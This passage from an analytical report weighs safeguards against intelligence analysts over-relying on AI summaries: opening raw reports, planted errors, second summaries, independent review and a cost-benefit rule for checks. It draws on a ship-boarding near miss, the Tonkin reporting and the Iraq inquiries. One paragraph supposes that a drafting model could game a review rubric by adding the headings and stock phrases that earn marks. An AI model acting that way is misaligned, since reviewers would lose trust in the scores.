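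In the letter, the senators also say tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard has ever kept human errors out of intelligence, and a service could meet this one only by giving up AI. Their request to search for undisclosed failures is more useful, because it could begin to show how common such errors are. Investigators with full access could also recover the analyst's questions, the chatbot's answers and the documents it used, if the system kept them.

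Two other members of Congress, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, raised the case on 29 October in a letter to the president that was mainly about his own use of chatbots. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on matters including how the White House preserves records of AI use (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

As Vincent describes it, a Senate bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about security incidents and worrying behaviour by their models. But a company whose model runs on a classified network might never learn that an analyst had received a false answer about a ship, so a similar episode could go unreported even under the bill.

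Neither Hegseth nor Clayton appears to have replied publicly to the senators, and no inspector general appears to have published a finding.

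## Which oversight practices guard against overreliance on a summarising system?

The officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship after examining the intelligence behind the report. An intelligence service could make that check routine and add others, but no public study appears to have tested such practices on analysts who work from machine summaries. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other tasks and from what governments did after earlier failures.

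Adopting a safeguard just because it sounds sensible would be risky. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that influential insiders shaped today's tradecraft norms without making their ideas testable, and that some of these norms may make analysis worse. Agencies adopted the analysis of competing hypotheses this way, and a later trial found that it did not make British analysts more accurate.

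### Opening the raw reports

Under this rule, nobody acts on a claim until someone other than its author has read its source material. The checker copies out the passage that supports each claim, then searches the file for reports the summary didn't cite. Both steps are necessary. In the missile example, reading the agent's reports would only confirm that the agent expected a test, while searching for other reports on the site would reveal the cancelled fuel delivery.

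Copying out the original passages would have exposed several of the altered details in NSA's Tonkin summaries. The ship episode is the best evidence that the rule works in practice, but it is a single, anonymously sourced case.

Analysts can lose touch with the raw reports even without AI. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) describes an Iraq analyst who was so busy writing short daily items that he stopped reading his incoming reports. A junior colleague with no expertise in Iraq's weapons picked out the ones that looked interesting. A summarising tool now does the colleague's job, probably better, but the senior analyst still doesn't read the raw reports.

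The commission wanted readers to be able to click from a judgment to at least part of the raw report behind it. It expected some analysts to object that readers could then redo the analysis themselves, and replied that analysts should be able to defend their reasoning.

Following the rule takes from a few minutes to several hours per report, and the checker needs clearance for every source. The check becomes a formality when the checker only has to sign a box marked "sources reviewed". Requiring the checker to copy out the passages makes this harder, because a supervisor can see whether the passages support the claims.

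### Labels, prompts and logs

A label warns readers that AI helped write a text, and logs let an investigator recover the prompts, the answers and the documents the model used. In the ship episode, a label might have prompted an earlier check, and logs would show where the error arose.

Some readers respond to this kind of information, as the West Point cadets did when they relied more on a well-tested adviser. But there appears to be no evidence that a plain "AI-assisted" label helps analysts catch more errors. If analysts use AI for nearly everything, readers will see the label on nearly every text and stop noticing it. Requiring analysts to state what the model did and how many of the cited reports a person had opened would be more informative.

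The Cipher Brief's contributor also wants analysts to record why they chose a particular model. In 2005 the Silberman-Robb commission proposed automatically recording who opened each item on the agencies' shared network, to measure information sharing. Such records could also show whether an analyst who cites ten reports opened any of them, though not whether the analyst read them.

Prompt logs are cheap to store, but they would be valuable to a foreign spy because they show what an intelligence service wants to know. Staff may also avoid asking awkward questions if they know that managers read their prompts. Logs also achieve little if nobody examines them until after a disaster.

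### Writing down a judgment first

An analyst can read a few of the original reports and write down the likely explanations, with a probability for each, before opening the summary. The record shows how far the summary changed the analyst's mind and, once the outcome is known, whether it helped. Writing down probabilities also exposes assumptions. If the analysts who followed Iran in 1978 had regularly written down the chance that the Shah would fall, they would at least have had to notice that they were assuming he would stay in power.

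This should help with the problem Marcoccia and colleagues found, that people almost stop answering "I don't know" once they can see an AI's answer. It is only a partial remedy, because participants in the aircraft experiment also answered before seeing any advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer.

The practice is also impossible when analysts only have time to read the summary, so it suits a sample of important questions better than a daily queue. Hurried analysts may enter a forecast of 50% every time. A manager could spot this by comparing the forecasts with what happened, but many intelligence questions never get a clear answer.

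### A second summary

A second summary is most useful where it disagrees with the first. If one summary cites "multiple sources" who expect a missile test and another cites only one agent, the analyst knows which reports to open. Someone who had summarised all 59 relevant Tonkin products without seeing NSA's selection would have given a very different account of the night.

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them may give false reassurance. A person is more likely to make different mistakes from a model but could take hours to check a long file.

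Research on visual search offers a loose comparison. A second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets in one study but not in another, both cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

Having software merge the two summaries into one is the easiest way to ruin the practice, because the analyst never sees where they differed.

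### Planted errors

Airport screeners examine thousands of bags that contain no weapon, and people who search for something rare tend to miss it. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to some of the bags on the screen. The screener learns immediately that the image was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take more training.

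An intelligence service could do the same by planting known errors in summaries. This would measure the share of bad summaries that its analysts catch, which no service seems to know. If an office planted 50 errors and its analysts caught 30, the estimated rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Planted targets can also improve vigilance. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters among similar ones, and in one experiment planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. The gain is modest, but several other remedies had failed in earlier research, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the screen people had not yet looked at.

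The benefit did not carry over to other targets. When the researchers planted only one of two letters, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked sooner at shapes resembling the planted letter but didn't inspect more of the screen. A service that planted only fabrications might therefore train its analysts to find fabrications and leave them no better at noticing a missing report. It would need to plant omissions, lost hedges and repeated sources as well.

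Searching for a letter is far simpler than judging a summary. In the first two experiments, the students also saw one planted trial for every three to five ordinary ones. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, and no service could fill that much of its analysts' reading with fakes. A few planted errors a month would be enough to measure vigilance over time but might not improve it.

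The main danger is that an analyst copies a planted falsehood into an email before learning that it is false. The system would have to hold back any text based on a planted summary until it had revealed the test. Planted summaries would also have to be realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that artificial-looking threat images could make the airport system less effective, and analysts would likewise learn to recognise unrealistic planted summaries. If managers used the scores to punish people, colleagues would warn each other about the tests.

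### Dissent that stays with the judgment

Under this rule, an agency that formally disagrees with a judgment can have its view included in every shortened version, in wording it approves. The State Department's intelligence bureau could have insisted on a line in the public White Paper on Iraq. If secrecy prevented the editors from naming an agency, they could still have written that the government's centrifuge experts disagreed.

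The historical cases show that dissents disappear as texts get shorter, but nobody seems to have tested whether a right to attach dissents to key judgments would prevent this or lead to better decisions. Software could enforce part of the right by blocking the export of a key judgment without its dissent. Attaching dissents would take up space and cause some delay, and offices might use the right to win minor arguments. Limiting it to disagreements that could change a decision would help, but someone would have to judge which ones qualify.

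The Silberman-Robb commission wanted formal procedures for filing dissents, but The Washington Times (2005) reported that agency heads would still decide whether to pass the dissents on. Agency heads were also the people most likely to have approved the majority view.

The commission also warned against an office whose only job is to disagree, because it would lose credibility and develop biases of its own. It preferred to assign different people to play devil's advocate case by case. Leaders ignored Israel's review unit in 2023, which fits the warning. But even when the assignment is temporary, colleagues discount an objection they know someone has been told to make. A right to dissent also does not help analysts who fear for their jobs, and Curlee argues that many now do.

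### Independent review

An ombudsman or inspector general can examine work without depending on the managers who approved it. The US analytic ombuds showed the value of this independence in January 2021 by reporting to senators that political pressure had affected analysis of the 2020 election. But analysts can only complain about distortions they notice. If a summary omits a report that nobody remembers, there may be no complaint, so the reviewer also needs the power to sample summaries at random and read their sources.

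Managers can also ignore a reviewer. In October 2026, GAO, Congress's investigative agency, published *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme. The audit recommended that the office in charge define who does what in its coordinating forum and how often the forum meets. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar issues.

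The office that reviews American intelligence products has a detailed rubric based on Directive 203. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people would give the same report the same score. They gave two hours of training to 15 people who had experience marking university essays, then had each rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters applied eight of the nine tradecraft standards, leaving out the one on changes from earlier judgments.

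| Number of raters averaged | Reliability (0 to 1) | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports. With a single rater, nearly two-thirds of the variation came from the rater's leniency, interpretation or mood. Averaging scores from several raters cancels out some of that variation. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *n* raters should have reliability of about *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which gives 0.63 for three raters, close to the measured 0.61. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters for each report.

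The raters also complained that the rubric rewarded box-ticking. Reports earned marks for separating information under headings, even when they did it badly. A report that gave a probability without explaining it could outscore one that explained it incorrectly. The standard on accurate judgments did not measure whether a judgment was right. It gave more points to unconditional judgments than to conditional ones, so "a missile test will take place" might have outscored "a test is likely if the fuel arrives".

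These results are a reason for caution about the AI coworkers that the CIA wants to use to check drafts against the standards. A model could give a draft the same score every time and still give marks for the wrong things. Running one model three times would not be the same as using three raters, because the formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If a model also writes the draft, it can easily include the headings and stock phrases that earn marks.

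A model could still be useful as one rater among several, particularly for mechanical points such as missing endnotes. An agency could test it by giving it a well-reasoned report without headings and a poorly reasoned one with them.

The raters had no intelligence experience and worked on simple, self-contained problems. Experienced reviewers might agree more, but real reports are harder to judge. Agreement also doesn't show that the raters were right about quality.

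### Reviews after errors

A post-mortem can find the step at which a summary went wrong, as Hanyok's reconstruction of the Tonkin reporting did. Preventing the next failure depends on acting on its recommendations. The Silberman-Robb commission made 74 recommendations and acknowledged that studies going back to 1949 had found many of the same faults.

Three months later the Bush Administration (2005) endorsed the objectives of 70 of them. It set three aside for further study and rejected one, which is classified. Endorsing an objective committed it to very little, as some of its replies show:

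| What the commission wanted | The administration's reply | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in all finished intelligence, with links to raw reports | Most analytic offices already had sourcing procedures; new computer systems should include links | Directive 206 made endnotes compulsory for many products, but in 2015 ODNI was still telling agencies to develop links |
| A way to find every product based on a report that an agency later withdrew | Analysts should have systems that can do this | No public evidence of one that works across all agencies |
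| Alternative hypotheses as a normal part of analysis | Training and guidance | Directive 203 requires them; RAND found in 2016 that agencies didn't systematically evaluate the techniques |
| Fair treatment of disagreement in the president's daily brief | Efforts were "already underway" | The briefs are secret |
| Routine reviews of finished intelligence | A new analytic integrity programme | ODNI reviews products regularly, but Marcoci and colleagues' results cast doubt on scores from a single rater |

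The United States introduced new rules and offices for intelligence analysis, but the public record does not show that its analysis became more accurate. Marcoci and colleagues cite critics who think the standards added nothing to existing practice and others who doubt that following them makes estimates more accurate.

Britain's inquiry, led by Lord Butler, reported in July 2004. According to an article in the CIA's journal, it was less accusatory than the US Senate's report and treated the failure over Iraq largely as a collective responsibility. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), its account of how it would carry out Butler's conclusions, contained several specific commitments:

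- a standing team to challenge draft assessments
- a professional head of intelligence analysis
- about one-third more staff for the central assessments team
- a senior officer to oversee the quality of reporting from MI6's sources
- a confidential guide for ministers and officials on the limits of intelligence

Six years later, in *Statement from Sir Gus O'Donnell and Sir Peter Ricketts*, the government told the public inquiry into the Iraq war that the assessments team had grown and that the professional head had been in place since September 2005. That post, PHIA, still exists.

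By 2011 the challenge team had merged into the professional head's office, which also handled training, careers and contacts with universities. It may have worked just as well there, but O'Donnell and Ricketts list its duties without giving an example of a judgment it changed. Their statement is also the government's account of its own performance.

The channel for dissent also changed. Butler had suggested giving civilian defence intelligence staff access to the Staff Counsellor, who already heard confidential concerns from staff at the intelligence agencies. The Ministry of Defence set up its own arrangement instead, and by 2011 its director general for human resources was in charge of it. An analyst might reasonably doubt that official's independence.

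Permanent posts and written rules survived better than independent challenge. Reviews of AI errors could follow the same pattern if agencies count new policies as success. A service could set a measurable target, such as halving the share of important reports missing from sampled summaries, and have outsiders check the result a year later. Small reviews of near misses would also be cheaper than a national inquiry, and staff might speak more freely when nobody had died.

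### Working without the tool

One safeguard is for analysts to summarise some files by hand regularly, perhaps one day a month. This is meant to prevent the loss of skill that Polish researchers may have found among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies.

The colonoscopy study is some evidence of the problem, but it didn't test whether occasional practice preserves skill. Practising one day in twenty would take 5% of an analyst's time. Managers under pressure would probably schedule the practice for quiet days and easy subjects, when analysts would learn the least from it.

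Analysts' skill was a problem long before language models. The Silberman-Robb commission found that the number of analysts had fallen by more than 33% from the late 1980s through most of the 1990s, that many of the best had left, and that those who remained had little time to train newcomers. A service that wants to know whether AI is weakening its analysts' skills further should therefore test them both before and after introducing a tool.

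### Pfaff's five recommendations

Pfaff's article of June 2026 is the most recent attempt in the CIA's journal to set out safeguards for generative AI. Pfaff offers five suggestions, which have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

1. *Separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts.* This would help investigators. It is difficult to follow when a summary influenced what an analyst thought but none of its words appear in the final text.
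2. *Strengthen dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques.* This has the weakest support. The best-known technique did not improve accuracy in the British trial, and sincere dissenters helped groups more than appointed ones did in Nemeth and colleagues' experiment.
3. *Combine several AI models with human judgment.* People are probably the more important half of this, since different models share many errors.
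4. *Train analysts to understand AI's limits.* The aircraft experiments leave it unclear whether training helps, and suggest that a short course could backfire.
5. *Introduce audit logs, validation and reviews after errors.* Past inquiries have been good at finding causes. The record after Iraq suggests adding deadlines and outside checks on whether anything improved.

Pfaff also asks how to prevent skill from deteriorating, but none of the five recommendations directly requires unaided work, and none requires anyone to open the raw reports before a service acts. Pfaff's view that AI cannot think or produce new knowledge is out of date, but the recommendations do not depend on it.

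### Do the checks cancel the time saved?

If analysts have to read the originals, write their own forecasts and compare two summaries, they might as well not use the tool. Speed also matters. CIA director John Ratcliffe told an audience in June that "we have to move fast" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*), and Schlickenmaier thinks agencies that don't change could become obsolete.

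The objection is a convincing argument against checking every summary. Suppose a service produces 1,000 summaries a week and each saves 20 minutes, for a total of 333 hours. If a thorough check takes 15 minutes, checking them all would take 250 hours. But if only 20 summaries could lead to action, the service could check those and a random 5% of the rest. Those 69 checks would take about 17 hours, so the service would keep 95% of the time saved.

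The random sample would catch few errors, but it would show how common they are. If 2% of the summaries were seriously wrong, checkers would find about one a week in the sample.

A service can estimate which summaries are worth checking. A check is worthwhile if *e* × *c* × *H* is greater than *t*, where *e* is the chance that a summary is seriously wrong, *c* is the chance that the check catches the error, *H* is the harm the error would do, measured in hours of work, and *t* is the time the check takes. With a 2% error rate, a 60% chance of catching the error and a 15-minute check, the harm has to exceed about 21 hours. An error in a digest of routine press coverage would rarely do that much harm, but one that led to boarding the wrong ship would do far more.

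It is hard to know the stakes in advance. The ship report began with a question about a cargo manifest, and a summary that leaves out a warning can make a dangerous subject look routine. It would be safer to require the full check whenever someone proposes to act on a claim, regardless of what its author thought it was for. Commanders who have only minutes may have to act without the check, but they should be told that nobody has read the sources.

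The ranking below reflects the strength of the evidence, not importance. Opening the raw reports ranks third because it has had little testing, but a service should adopt it first, since it is the most direct way to find out whether a claim is true.

| Rank | Practice | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted errors | Controlled experiments on visual search; long use in airports | No test on written summaries; no benefit for types of error never planted |
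| 2 | Independent review by three or more people | Marcoci and colleagues' test of the official rubric | Consistent scores may still be wrong |
| 3 | Opening the raw reports before action | The ship episode; errors that researchers later found in the Tonkin originals | No trial; omissions require a wider search |
| 4 | A second summary | Mixed results from visual search; models known to share errors | No test with intelligence reports |
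| 5 | Writing down a judgment first | Some people in the aircraft experiment still switched to wrong advice | No comparison with and without the practice |
| 6 | Regular unaided work | One observational study of skill loss among doctors | No test of the remedy |
| 7 | Labels, prompts and logs | Cadets took account of how well tested an adviser was | No evidence that labels help analysts catch errors |
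| 8 | Reviews after errors | Inquiries found causes, and some reforms lasted | No proof that later analysis was more accurate |
| 9 | Dissent carried into every version | Historical cases in which it was missing | No test at all |
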